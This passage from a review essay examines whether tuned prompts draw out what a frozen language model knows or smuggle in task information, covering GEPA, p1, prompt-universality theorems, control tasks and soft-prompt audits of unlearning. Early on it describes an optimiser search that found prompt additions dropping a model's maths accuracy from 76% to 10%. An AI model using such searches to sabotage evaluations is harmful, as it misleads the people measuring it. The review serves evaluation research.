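The next rewrite on the same branch brought the score to 94.4. It added advice for particular cases, such as making clear that a character profile is fictional and replacing the course code "HHV" with "an interdisciplinary health minor". The course code almost certainly came from a training example. The best prompt at the end of the search included a person's name and a place name as examples of what to remove.

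Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average test score from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA reached 54.9, while a form of reinforcement learning that trained added weights reached 48.9. Agrawal and colleagues present GEPA as a more efficient way to adapt a model. But the higher scores may overstate what the model itself knows, because the prompt may now contain some of the lessons that training would have stored in weights.

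The same search can also make a model look much worse. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to find additions to a prompt that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while leaving the task description intact. The resulting prompt mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, even though the model's mathematical ability was unchanged. The main cause was that the model ended most answers by copying the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of filling it in.

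### How task information gets into a prompt

Worked examples are the most direct way for a prompt to supply knowledge, since they contain answers. Rules inferred from errors can also supply it, as in the privacy task, and so can the optimiser model's own knowledge. For two harder tasks, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, to produce the worked examples for Llama-3-8B. With the full method, the smaller model's score on one of these tasks, a set of logic puzzles, rose from 69.1 to 79.4, but it was following examples of reasoning that GPT-4o had written.

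Formatting instructions are usually less of a worry. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 38.0 to 69.0. Much of GEPA's prompt for the final answer is about keeping it short, for example by giving only a nickname or a plain "yes". If the marking requires an exact match, as it did in Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' version of the task, a correct but wordy answer gets no credit, so instructions to be brief make the score a better measure of what the model knows.

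But the same prompt contains three questions with their answers, one of which identifies Zipcar as a "car-sharing company". These answers have little direct use for other questions, though they show the expected style. Elsewhere, the prompt instructs the model to rely on its own knowledge when the retrieved summaries are incomplete or conflict, which is elicitation in the ordinary sense. A single tuned prompt can therefore both elicit knowledge and supply information.

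GEPA is designed to copy facts into the prompt. Its standing instructions tell the optimiser model to find all "niche and domain specific factual information" in the examples and feedback and include it, because the target model may not have it later. This is sensible engineering, but it undermines the assumption that a tuned prompt only brings out what the model already knows.

The clearest case involves code for a new type of AMD chip. GPT-4o had up to ten attempts at each program, with error messages between attempts, and its code used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. Letting it look up passages in technical manuals raised this to 16.33%. With a single prompt written by GEPA and without the manuals, GPT-4o reached 26.85%. The prompt lists which files to include and warns against functions that the chip's software may not support. During tuning, error messages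 could trigger searches of the manuals, and the results went into the feedback. The team also tuned the prompt on the same tasks it used for the final score.

### Why unchanged weights are not enough

The search builds the prompt from labelled examples, feedback and the optimiser model's knowledge. Better information from any of these can raise the score without changing the tested model's weights. Unchanged weights, which people sometimes cite to defend a tuned score, therefore don't show that the score reflects only what the model already knew.

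In the chip example, GPT-4o's use of facts from a manual isn't evidence that its weights held those facts, whether it looks them up while writing code or is given them in the prompt. Some of the improvement may still be elicitation, since GPT-4o already knew the programming language and may have needed only a hint about which kind of operation to use. The score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from elicitation and how much came from the added facts.

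Reading the prompt helps more here than with soft prompts, because a reader can see whether it contains information such as a list of supported functions. Aali and colleagues report a MIPROv2 instruction for medical calculations that casts the model as an expert in a busy emergency room and warns that a patient's life may be at stake. The instruction contains no formula, so it can hardly have taught the model medicine. But MIPROv2 also adds worked examples, which could teach a method.

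### When the search succeeds

An optimiser can only make progress if better prompts score higher than worse ones. Chen and colleagues warn that a prompt tested mostly on easy questions will look better than it is. Methods that learn from records of past use are particularly prone to this error because they don't test every prompt on the same questions. Chen and colleagues instead estimate how the score would change if the prompt changed and the question stayed the same, then use the estimate to choose a prompt for each question. When they replaced this estimate with an ordinary prediction of the score, the results got worse, especially on hard questions.

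Chance is a problem even when every prompt faces the same questions. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, take *N* prompts and sample *M* answers to one question with each. If prompt *n* leads to a correct answer with probability *pₙ*, and *p̄* is the average of these probabilities, the expected variance of the measured scores is

((N − 1)/N²) Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first part is noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. It shrinks as *M* grows. The second part reflects real differences between the prompts. The search works when these differences are large compared with the noise.

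The noise in a measured score can easily be larger than the real difference between prompts. Suppose a prompt gives the model a 50% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly. If the model answers each question once, the measured score will typically be off by about nine percentage points, which is enough to hide a real improvement of two or three.

Gao and colleagues tested prompt tuning on IFBench, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, and on AIME, a mathematics competition. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small Alibaba model, with reinforcement learning to write prompts for a second copy, whose weights stayed fixed. On IFBench, the candidate prompts differed clearly in quality, and tuning raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%. On AIME, random variation in the scores outweighed the differences between prompts. Tuning on all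 30 questions from 2024 raised accuracy on the 2025 questions only from 47.0% to 47.2%, and GEPA, another prompt optimiser, reached 46.9%.

Using more questions didn't solve the problem. It reduces the noise, but on AIME a prompt that helps with one question may hurt on another, so the prompts' average scores also move closer together. The p1 method therefore tunes on the few questions where the candidate prompts differ most. Tuning on two questions from the 2024 competition raised the score on the 2026 competition from 54.4% to 62.2%, and the score on the 2025 competition was 54.0%. The resulting prompt also helped on another mathematics competition and on a larger model from the same family.

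Results depended on the choice of tuning questions. A different pair gave 50.1% on the 2025 competition. Tuning on a single question gave 47.8% in one case and 45.0% in another, even though each prompt had improved on the question used to tune it. A model with 1.7 billion weights gained just over one point with its best pair. On IFBench, where a good prompt tends to help with most questions, tuning on the full set of 64 worked better than any smaller selection.

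"Two questions" also understates how much labelled data p1 used. Gao and colleagues had to score candidate prompts on all 30 questions to find the pair, and they needed the answers to do so. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* had criticised the same kind of hidden selection five years earlier.

The best prompt from p1 asks the model to write out its unedited thoughts, including doubts, dead ends and backtracking, and the published excerpt contains no mathematics. GEPA's prompt, which includes a rule about line segments of fixed length between two axes, apparently taken from a training problem, didn't help on the new competition. The seven-point gain from p1 is therefore fairly good evidence of ability that the model already had. It also shows that the model hadn't reached its limit, even though GEPA failed to improve the score.

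## What theory says a prompt can add to a fixed model

One defence of tuned prompts is that a prompt can only select among things the model already does. If that were true, frozen weights would guarantee more than the last section suggested, because a prompt could never add a behaviour. Researchers have tested the idea by proving what prompts can and can't get from a transformer, the kind of network behind BERT, GPT and most later language models. Some of the theorems hold for any transformer, but others hold only for one whose weights researchers chose to make the proof work, and these tell us much less about real models.

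### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about which task the model is facing. A model trained on text from many sources predicts better if it can tell from the opening of a text which source it came from. They call each source a task. A perfectly trained model would then predict as follows:

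p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | task, text so far) × p(task | text so far)

The sum runs over all the tasks in training. A prompt changes how probable each task seems, but it doesn't add new ones. The formula assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent this ideal predictor and that training fully succeeds, so it describes real language models only approximately.

The main example uses coin flips. Each task is a coin with its own probability of heads, and all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common in training. After *n* flips with *h* heads, the ideal model gives heads a probability of

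(h + 1)/(n + 2)

Suppose we want the model to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prefix of eight flips with one head gives the correct prediction, 2/10, but another head would raise it to 3/11, or 27%. A prefix of 998 flips with 199 heads also gives 20%, and another head would barely change it. Genewein and colleagues show that a long enough prefix of ordinary tokens can make the ideal model nearly optimal for any single task that had some probability in training.

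This fails for a mixture of tasks. Suppose someone picks one of two coins with equal probability, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, and then keeps flipping it. The best predictor starts with a 50% probability of heads and never goes above 80%. After five heads in a row it gives just under 80%, whereas the model with no prefix gives 6/7, or 86%. A prefix of four heads and four tails makes the model update too little, so after five heads it gives only 67%.

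No other sequence of flips makes the model optimal either. After any sequence, the model has a single most likely bias for the coin, and probability decreases on both sides of it, whereas the mixture has two separate peaks, at 20% and 80%. So a prompt can fail even though the model saw both coins in training. This result depends on the training data, however. A model trained on only these two coins would already have two peaks, and a balanced prefix could preserve them.

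Genewein and colleagues checked this on two small networks, a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time. They tried all 64 ordinary prefixes of six flips, and none was optimal for the 20% coin, because the formula can give 12.5% or 25% but nothing in between. Six soft prompt vectors did reach the optimum. On the two-coin mixture, soft prompts helped but fell short of the optimum, even with 25 vectors. LoRA and full fine-tuning both got the transformer there.

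A soft prompt can therefore do things that no ordinary prompt of the same length can. The team also tuned soft prompts for untrained networks with random weights. The transformer came close to the ideal predictor on the two-coin mixture and on coins of every kind, but it quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. The LSTM hardly improved.

The transformer was untrained, so its success with coin flips can't come from knowledge acquired in training. A random network does a lot of arithmetic that a prompt might put to use, but the information about which arithmetic suits coin flips came from the tuning examples.

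A prompt can select a task the model learned in training and add information at the same time. Language models learn, among other tasks, to use facts stated earlier in a text. If a prompt says that the capital of an invented country is Zorbel, the model can use this ability to answer "Zorbel", though its weights never held that fact. Being limited to tasks from training therefore restricts a model little if those tasks include following the prompt. Genewein and colleagues discuss an extreme case, a theoretical predictor that gives some probability to every pattern a computer could generate. A prompt could make it approximate any such pattern, but the prompt might have to be very long.

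### What a prefix does to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, make a more mechanical case for the view that prompts only elicit. They look at a single attention layer in an arbitrary trained transformer. Suppose one position in a question gives 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three question tokens. If a prefix attracts half the attention, the three tokens get 30%, 15% and 5%, so the first token still gets twice as much as the second.

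For a prefix with one position, the output of a simple attention layer becomes

new output = a · v + (1 − a) · old output

Here *a* is the share of attention the prefix receives and *v* is a fixed vector it contributes. The question affects how strongly the layer moves towards *v*, but not the direction. A longer prefix contributes several vectors, and their mix can vary with the question, though it hardly varied in the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined.

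Their example is a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. To sort in descending order, it would have to look for the largest number first instead of the smallest. Fine-tuning taught it to do this, but prefix-tuning didn't. The number of adjustable parameters wasn't the whole explanation, because in their experiments fine-tuning an equally small number could teach a new task. They conclude that prompts and prefixes can elicit and combine skills, but may be unable to teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

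The algebra holds for any weights, but only if the layer receives the same question vectors with and without the prefix, which is guaranteed only in the first layer. The prefix alters the vectors that later layers receive, so those layers may well attend to different parts of the question. The conclusion about whole models therefore rests more on the experiments than on the proof.

A long prefix can also change attention in a way that the fixed ratios don't capture. If the prefix attracts nearly all the attention, the layer's old output almost disappears. The new output then depends mainly on which prefix vectors each question attends to, and these can differ from question to question.

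Even if the limit held for a whole model, it would give little protection to factual probing. A prefix can raise the probability of "French" for every question about native languages with a fixed push in one direction, which requires no new attention pattern.

However, the same paper also proves that one soft vector can select far more behaviours than one hard token can. If a vocabulary has *V* tokens, and each question and each answer is one token, there are *V* to the power *V* ways to assign answers to questions. For a vocabulary of ten, that is ten billion, of which a one-token hard prompt can select at most ten. Petrov and colleagues build a transformer in which one soft vector can select any of them. Each number in the vector stores the answer to one question, so the transformer only has to read the vector as a lookup table. They chose the transformer's weights for this purpose, so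 the theorem does not show whether a trained language model can read such a table.

### Proofs that a prompt can supply a function

Several other papers prove forms of universality, meaning that one fixed transformer can approximate any function in a large class if given the right prompt. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves this for functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function if given the right prefix. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the paper's transformer needs more layers as the sequence gets longer.

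*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) needs only a few prompt tokens, using an eight-layer transformer with an unusual mathematical function in its first layer. *Ask, and it shall be given* goes furthest, describing a single transformer of finite size that can compute anything a computer can, given a suitable prompt. The prompt works like a program that the transformer runs.

All these results rely on transformers with specially constructed weights. They show that a prompt can in principle supply the whole task while the weights stay fixed, but training may never produce weights like these. The prompts can also be impractically large. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, calculate that one published construction, with vectors the size of BERT-base's, would need a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) numbers to memorise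 two short question–answer pairs.

In August 2026, *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* removed the need for special weights. Hsu and Lai (2026) use a transformer with one attention layer, one head and random weights that are never trained. They prove that, with probability 1, soft prompts exist that make it approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired. The function must change gradually, without jumps, and its inputs must lie on a smooth, bounded shape such as the surface of a sphere. Each question is a single point on that shape, and each answer is a single number.

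The proof uses an old statistical method that predicts the answer to a new question by averaging the answers to known questions, with more weight on the nearest ones:

prediction(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Here x is the new question, xᵢ is a known question and yᵢ is its answer. The number *h* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Attention also takes a weighted average, and it also gets its weights from exponentials, so Hsu and Lai can make the two match:

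1. Use one prompt vector for each known question.
2. Choose the vector so that a new question attends to it in proportion to wᵢ.
3. Also choose it so that the information it passes on is yᵢ.
4. Raise the attention to all the prompt vectors together until the question's attention to itself no longer matters.

For each vector, this gives a few linear equations with many unknowns. Hsu and Lai's experiments with a sphere had five equations and 256 unknowns. With random weights, a solution almost surely exists, so the prompt can be calculated without a search.

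This is consistent with the attention argument because the question here has only one token, so there are no ratios within it to preserve. The prompt takes almost all of the attention, and the question determines how that attention is divided among the stored answers. Petrov and colleagues rarely saw trained prefixes work this way, but Hsu and Lai's construction depends on it.

For interpreting tuned scores, this is a much stronger counterexample than the specially built models. The weights are random, so all the information about the function comes from the examples used to make the prompt. The result also extends to unseen questions, because the network fills in answers between the stored ones. A model with frozen weights and no prior knowledge can therefore score well on new questions.

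The construction is very different from a language model answering questions about people and places. It needs a prompt vector for every known example, and on the sphere, halving the average squared error takes about four times as many vectors. It also relies on similar questions having similar answers. Two people with similar names can easily have different birthplaces, so storing one birthplace wouldn't help much with predicting the other. Native languages fit this assumption better, since French-sounding names often belong to French speakers.

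A prompt that exists may also be hard to find by tuning. In the experiments, the calculated prompts matched the statistical method almost perfectly. When only the attention weights were random, prompts tuned with gradients did slightly better than the calculated ones. But when the whole network was random, tuning found no useful prompt, probably because the random weights made the attention scores too large for gradient methods. Hsu and Lai leave open whether the proof extends to deeper networks with the other parts of a normal transformer.

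### Limits on what a prompt can store

Meyer and colleagues prove limits that apply to transformers of any depth with any fixed weights. They assume that the input and output vectors have a maximum size and, to keep the mathematics simple, leave out one standard step that rescales the vectors. Their first result is that the number of question–answer pairs a prompt can reliably store grows no faster than

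C × (prompt length / length of each pair)

The constant C depends on the model and on how accurate the answers have to be. The proof is a counting argument. Nearly identical prompts produce nearly identical outputs, so only a limited number of prompts of a given length produce meaningfully different outputs. The number of possible answer lists grows exponentially with the number of questions and soon exceeds that limit, after which no prompt of that length can produce most of them.

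The worry about tuned prompts remains despite this limit. Hsu and Lai's prompts store one example per vector, so the number of stored examples grows linearly with the number of vectors. That is enough for a prompt to store a few hundred training answers, or a rule that covers them.

Their second result is that each transformer can memorise only a limited amount from a prompt, however long the prompt is. But the bound on that amount grows exponentially with the length of the model's vectors. Real models have hundreds or thousands of numbers per vector, so the bound can be far larger than any list of facts a researcher would test, and it isn't a useful estimate of the actual limit.

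The limits are much tighter for a single layer. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the weights, there are sets of examples that no prompt, however long, can make a given layer memorise. Meyer and colleagues extend this to layers with several attention heads, provided the vectors are long enough compared with the number of heads, as they are in BERT-base.

In their version, two questions differ in the first token but share the last one, where the model gives its answer. The layer's output combines one part that depends on the prompt and another that depends on the differing token. The prompt can't redirect the second part, so it can't move the two answers independently. Petrov and colleagues described the same obstacle. It explains how a single layer can be universal for Hsu and Lai's one-token questions and still fail on a pair of two-token ones. The proof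 doesn't carry over to models with many layers, where a later layer can process what an earlier one has changed.

### Limits of hard prompts

Most of the universality proofs are about soft prompts, while the optimisers in the last section write ordinary text, known as hard prompts. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (September 2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues prove that hard prompts are incomplete, meaning that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to give every possible set of answers to within a chosen error. The theorem assumes that the prompt's length is at most some polynomial in the length of the answers, such as their length squared, and sets no limit on how long the answers may be.

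Yu and colleagues show that a builder who knows the questions in advance can construct a transformer that hard prompts can steer to any set of answers, provided the answers have a maximum length. LAMA's answers are one token long, so incompleteness does not rule out a hard prompt adding answers there.

Yu and colleagues also prove limits for any transformer when prompts are very short or very long. A prompt much shorter than the answer makes little difference to the average error per token, because its influence fades as the answer gets longer. If the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the probability of any given answer becomes almost the same for all questions that have the same length and end with the same token. The theorems don't give the prompt length at which this happens for a particular model, and it could be well beyond the lengths people use. Prompts whose length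 is proportional to the answer's avoid both problems in some transformers, but not all. The paper also relates prompt length to the number of examples needed for a score to hold on new questions, which a later section covers.

Yu and colleagues' other main result is that finding the best hard prompt of limited length is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which none is known. They prove this by turning logic puzzles into transformers and questions, so that a good prompt exists only if the puzzle has a solution. The problem remains NP-hard even for a single question with a single answer.

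These are specially built worst cases. Finding a good prompt for an actual language model may be much easier, and the optimisers in the last section often find one. But no known method is guaranteed to find the best prompt in every case within a reasonable time, which is another reason not to conclude from a failed search that a model lacks an ability.

### How much information fits in a prompt

The number of bits a prompt can carry sets an upper limit on how much information it could add. A choice among *V* tokens carries at most log₂ *V* bits, and a number stored in 16 bits carries at most 16. The table gives this limit for some of the prompts described earlier, assuming 16-bit numbers throughout.

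| Prompt | Calculation | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens from BERT's vocabulary | 5 × log₂ 30,000 | 74 |
| Five OptiPrompt vectors for BERT-base | 5 × 768 × 16 | 61,440 |
| One soft vector of 4,096 numbers | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| One prefix position in GPT-2 Medium | 49,152 × 16 | 786,432 |

A list of answers for 800 facts, each chosen from LAMA's 21,000 candidates, takes up to about 11,500 bits to store. That is too much for five ordinary tokens, but five soft vectors have room for several such lists.

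A pattern shared by the training and test facts may take up far less space than the individual facts. Naming one common answer out of 21,000 takes about 14 bits. Even a five-token hard prompt can encode a pattern such as "the answer is usually French", so a prompt's small capacity doesn't prove that it added nothing.

These figures are upper limits, and a model may be unable to use most of the bits. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much a frozen model can use. They tuned a single input vector for each text and checked whether the model could reproduce the text word for word from that vector alone. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens.

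Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying an arbitrary token takes 17 bits. At that rate, the vector's 65,536 bits would hold about 3,860 tokens, and 1,568 tokens would use around 40% of that capacity. Ordinary text requires less information from the vector because the model can predict much of it by itself. Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit depended on how unpredictable a text was to the model, not on its length. If a text needs an average of three bits per token beyond what the model can predict, 1,568 tokens need about 4,700 bits, or 7% of the vector's nominal capacity.

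The weights supplied the grammar, common phrases and general knowledge that made the reproduced text predictable, and the vector supplied the rest. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the model had memorised the passage in training. We can't tell from ordinary text how much came from the weights and how much from the vector, which is why the experiments with random strings in the next section are useful.

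## Experiments on models that cannot know the answer

A soft prompt can hold a long list of answers, and five ordinary tokens are enough to point to the most common one. To test whether tuning uses this capacity, researchers have tuned prompts for models that cannot know the answers, because the model's weights are random, the answers are random, or the facts are invented. Any success must then come from the tuning.

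### Control tasks

The method comes from research on probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to find out what information the vectors contain. For example, a probe might learn to predict from a word's vector whether the word is a noun or a verb. But with enough labelled examples, the probe could also memorise which words are nouns, and its score would then be weak evidence about the model.

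Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and used that label wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might be a verb throughout. No language model could have learned these labels from ordinary text, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its label. This is the control task. Selectivity compares it with the real one:

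selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In a test on ELMo, a language model from 2018, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real labels right and 92.8% of the random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. The control shows that the larger probe could have got most of its score by memorising, but not that it did. Judged only by accuracy on the real labels, the two probes would be equally good evidence about ELMo.

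Testing on new sentences doesn't solve this problem, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Shrinking the probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 does help. It raised selectivity to 16.6, with 97.2% accuracy on the real task.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, recommends treating low selectivity as a sign that the probe may have used spurious features. A tuned prompt may also use such features, since it too is fitted to labelled examples.

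### What the tuning facts give away

Zhong and colleagues studied this question in factual probing. On LAMA, BERT-base scored 31.1% with hand-written prompts and 34.1% with the best single prompts from Jiang and colleagues' collection. It scored 42.2% with the five-token prompts released by AutoPrompt's developers, and 48.6% with OptiPrompt. By the lower-bound argument, BERT must store at least 48.6% of the facts.

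Before testing any prompts, the team checked how many LAMA answers one could predict from the tuning facts without a language model. No fact appears in both sets. Even so, giving the most common answer in the tuning facts for each relation scored 17.3%. A Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that also looks at the words in the subject's name, scored 24.6%. It picks the answer *o* with the highest value of

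P(o | r) × P(o | w₁) × P(o | w₂) × …

The first factor is how common the answer is for relation *r*. Each other factor reflects how often the answer appeared with one word of the name in the tuning facts.

Using the words in the subject's name greatly improved accuracy for some relations. For "manufacturer", accuracy rose from 8.9% with the most common answer to 62.0%, because product names often include the manufacturer, as in Chevrolet Impala and BMW M Coupe. For "member of", it rose from 2.2% to 59.6%, largely because organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA. For other relations, the most common answer is often correct even without these clues, since 72% of the places in LAMA's "continent" relation, for example, are in Antarctica.

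So the tuning facts contain plenty of information about the test facts, but a classifier can use patterns that a prompt might not be able to.

### Tuning prompts for a random BERT

Zhong and colleagues reset every weight in BERT to a random value, then tuned prompts for the resulting network, which had BERT's structure but had not been trained on any text. OptiPrompt got 19.9% right on a slightly reduced set of LAMA facts.

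Nearly all of these correct answers came from prompts that made the network give the most common answer every time. That was enough to score 60.1% on native languages and 72.3% on continents. The exception was "languages spoken", where the most common answer accounted for only 7.3 points of a 25.3% score, and the network answered English for some people and French for others. Its answer may have depended on the person's name or varied at random between the two languages.

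The team also scrambled only BERT's word embeddings and left the other weights unchanged. OptiPrompt then did better on several relations than always guessing the most common answer. It scored 45.8% on "member of", compared with 2.2% for guessing, and 42.8% on which jurisdiction a legal term applies to, compared with 9.6%. Many of the legal terms contain the name of the jurisdiction, as in "Governor of Tasmania", so the intact layers may have been copying it.

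With its trained weights, BERT scored 50.8% on the reduced set with OptiPrompt and 30.6% with hand-written prompts. It isn't sound to correct the OptiPrompt score by subtracting the random network's 19.9%, which would leave 30.9% and remove almost the whole benefit of tuning. The subtraction can remove too much, because BERT may well have learned that a particular French novelist speaks French, even though the random network also gets that fact right. It can also remove too little, because the optimiser can exploit more in a trained network than in a random one.

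AutoPrompt shows how much more. On the random network, it scored zero. On the trained BERT, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. The clearest case is the relation "position held", for which the prompt was the person's name followed by

explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___

BERT predicted "bishop" for every person in the test. About 27% of them were bishops, so the optimised prompt scored 27.2%, compared with 8.0% for the hand-written one, but the answers contain no information about any individual. The ban on proper nouns and known answers in the prompt didn't prevent this, because the word "consecrated" seems to have led BERT to "bishop" just as effectively.

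The same thing can happen with readable prompts, even when nothing in the wording suggests a preferred answer. The hand-written template was "[X] has the position of ___". One prompt selected by Jiang and colleagues' method only adds the word "a" before the gap. With that change, BERT answered "bishop" 50.9% of the time instead of 9.5%, and accuracy doubled to 16.1%.

### Easy and hard facts

These controls show that tuning can supply answers, but not how much of the trained BERT's improvement came from this. To investigate, Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact is easy if at least one of three models fitted to the tuning facts predicts it correctly: the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT fine-tuned from random weights, or a BERT fine-tuned from random embeddings. All other facts are hard.

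| Prompts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt gets about 3,600 more easy facts right than the hand-written prompts do, a gain of 34.1 points, and about 2,040 more hard ones, a gain of 8.7 points. The easy facts therefore account for 64% of its total gain. For AutoPrompt, they account for 83%.

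These shares are approximate because the accuracies in the table are averages over relations, and each relation counts equally however many facts it contains. For example, the easy set has 791 facts about manufacturers and only one about which place a city is the capital of. If OptiPrompt's result for each relation is weighted by its number of facts, the easy share is about 68%.

Some of the gain on easy facts may still come from facts that were already in BERT's weights. A fact that can be guessed from the tuning data may also be stored in the model, and BERT already got 41.5% of the easy facts right with untuned, hand-written prompts.

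The gain on hard facts is not all recall either. A fact is hard only because three particular models failed to predict it, and some other pattern in the tuning data might have predicted it. The trained BERT can also combine a pattern from the tuning facts with general knowledge from its weights, such as which names sound Norwegian. But the hard set can also understate recall, since it contains few facts with the most common answer. A prompt that favours that answer will get hard facts wrong even if BERT learned them in pretraining. For instance, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt placed the Welsh mountain Snowdon in Antarctica, while one of Jiang and colleagues' prompts correctly gave Europe.

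Individual relations are sometimes easier to interpret than the totals. For musical instruments, OptiPrompt raised accuracy on the easy facts from 7.8% to 88.1% but lowered it on the hard ones from 7.5% to 1.4%. We would expect this pattern if the prompt made BERT mostly answer "piano", the most common instrument in the tuning data, so the result is poor evidence that BERT knows which instrument each musician plays.

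The hand-written template for citizenship, "[X] is ___ citizen", scored 0%. Its grammar calls for an adjective, but only a country name was marked correct. For the Norwegian politician Jens Evensen, BERT filled the gap with "Danish", which is wrong, but "Norwegian" would also have been marked wrong because the answer on file was "Norway". OptiPrompt got 39.0% of the hard citizenship facts right, and this relation alone accounts for about 15% of its total gain on hard facts. Much of that contribution probably corrects an unfairly low score.

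Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better than earlier methods both at learning from the tuning data and at eliciting facts. That seems right, but it means 48.6% is not a lower bound on what BERT knows.

### Audits of deliberate forgetting

The same problem has turned up in audits of machine unlearning, where more is at stake. Developers sometimes want to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous information from a trained model. Retraining from scratch is usually too expensive, so they use unlearning methods, which aim to remove it by adjusting the weights. Auditors then need to check whether the information is gone or only harder to reach, and one suggestion was to tune a soft prompt to recover it.

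Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of audit on models that had never been trained on the information. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. Some copies of the model were trained on TOFU, some were trained on it and then put through one of seven unlearning methods, and some were never trained on it. For each question, the team measured how many soft prompt vectors (soft tokens) it took to make the model produce the answer given in TOFU.

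If the audit worked, the models that had never seen TOFU should have needed many more vectors. With the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, they needed 3.07 on average, compared with 2.95 for the models trained on the fictional authors. The averages after unlearning were between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. The results for Llama 3 were similar, but Llama 2 is the cleaner comparison because it came out before TOFU.

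Finding no significant difference is fairly weak evidence by itself, since the number of vectors varied widely between questions. The team's other experiment is more convincing. They tuned soft prompts to produce strings of random characters, which can't have been in the training data. One vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced over 400. With 94 possible characters, a random string of 150 takes about 980 bits to specify, or 1.5% of the nominal capacity of one vector, so the prompts had ample room to encode the text and the model only had to decode it.

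Chen and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They didn't test hard prompts, which consist of ordinary tokens and are much weaker at forcing a particular output, so their result doesn't show whether an audit with hard prompts could work.

This also doesn't show that the unlearning methods work. Chen and colleagues found that one model, which was supposed to have forgotten the Harry Potter books, still produced the information when they reworded the questions. Since the reworded questions didn't contain the answers, the model's responses are much better evidence of remaining knowledge than answers obtained with a soft prompt tuned to produce them.

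### One known answer or many unseen ones

In the audit study, Chen and colleagues tuned each prompt to produce one answer they already had, then checked whether the model produced it. The prompt can supply the whole answer, so success is almost no evidence of what the weights store. In the LAMA experiments, Zhong and colleagues tuned each prompt on up to 1,000 facts and tested it on others. A prompt tuned this way can't encode the birthplace of someone outside the tuning set, and can help with that person only through patterns that the tuning and test sets share.

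The results with random strings therefore don't justify dismissing every score from a tuned prompt, but they do show that getting a model to output something with a soft prompt doesn't prove the model knows it.

When facts share no patterns, correct answers about facts left out of the tuning are strong evidence that the model already knew them. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this principle to audit unlearning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, although they fine-tuned the model instead of tuning a prompt. They took facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest.

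Learning when one event happened shouldn't reveal the year of another, so the retraining could not teach the model the test answers. Yet for knowledge from the original training, it brought accuracy back to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would recover some of that accuracy but far from all of it, so most of the information had apparently stayed in the weights.

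Deeb and Roger also explain why measuring the effort needed to recover a fact isn't enough. If a model relearns a fact after 50 training steps, we can't tell whether 50 is few or many without knowing how many steps a model that never held the fact would need. Chen and colleagues provided this baseline for soft prompts by comparing trained and untrained models, and both needed about three vectors.

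### Random models and random labels disagree

Running a control every time and reporting it next to the score may not fix these problems, because different controls can lead to opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues found this when they tuned 200-position prefixes on a large set of labelled examples to make the smallest GPT-2 label parts of speech.

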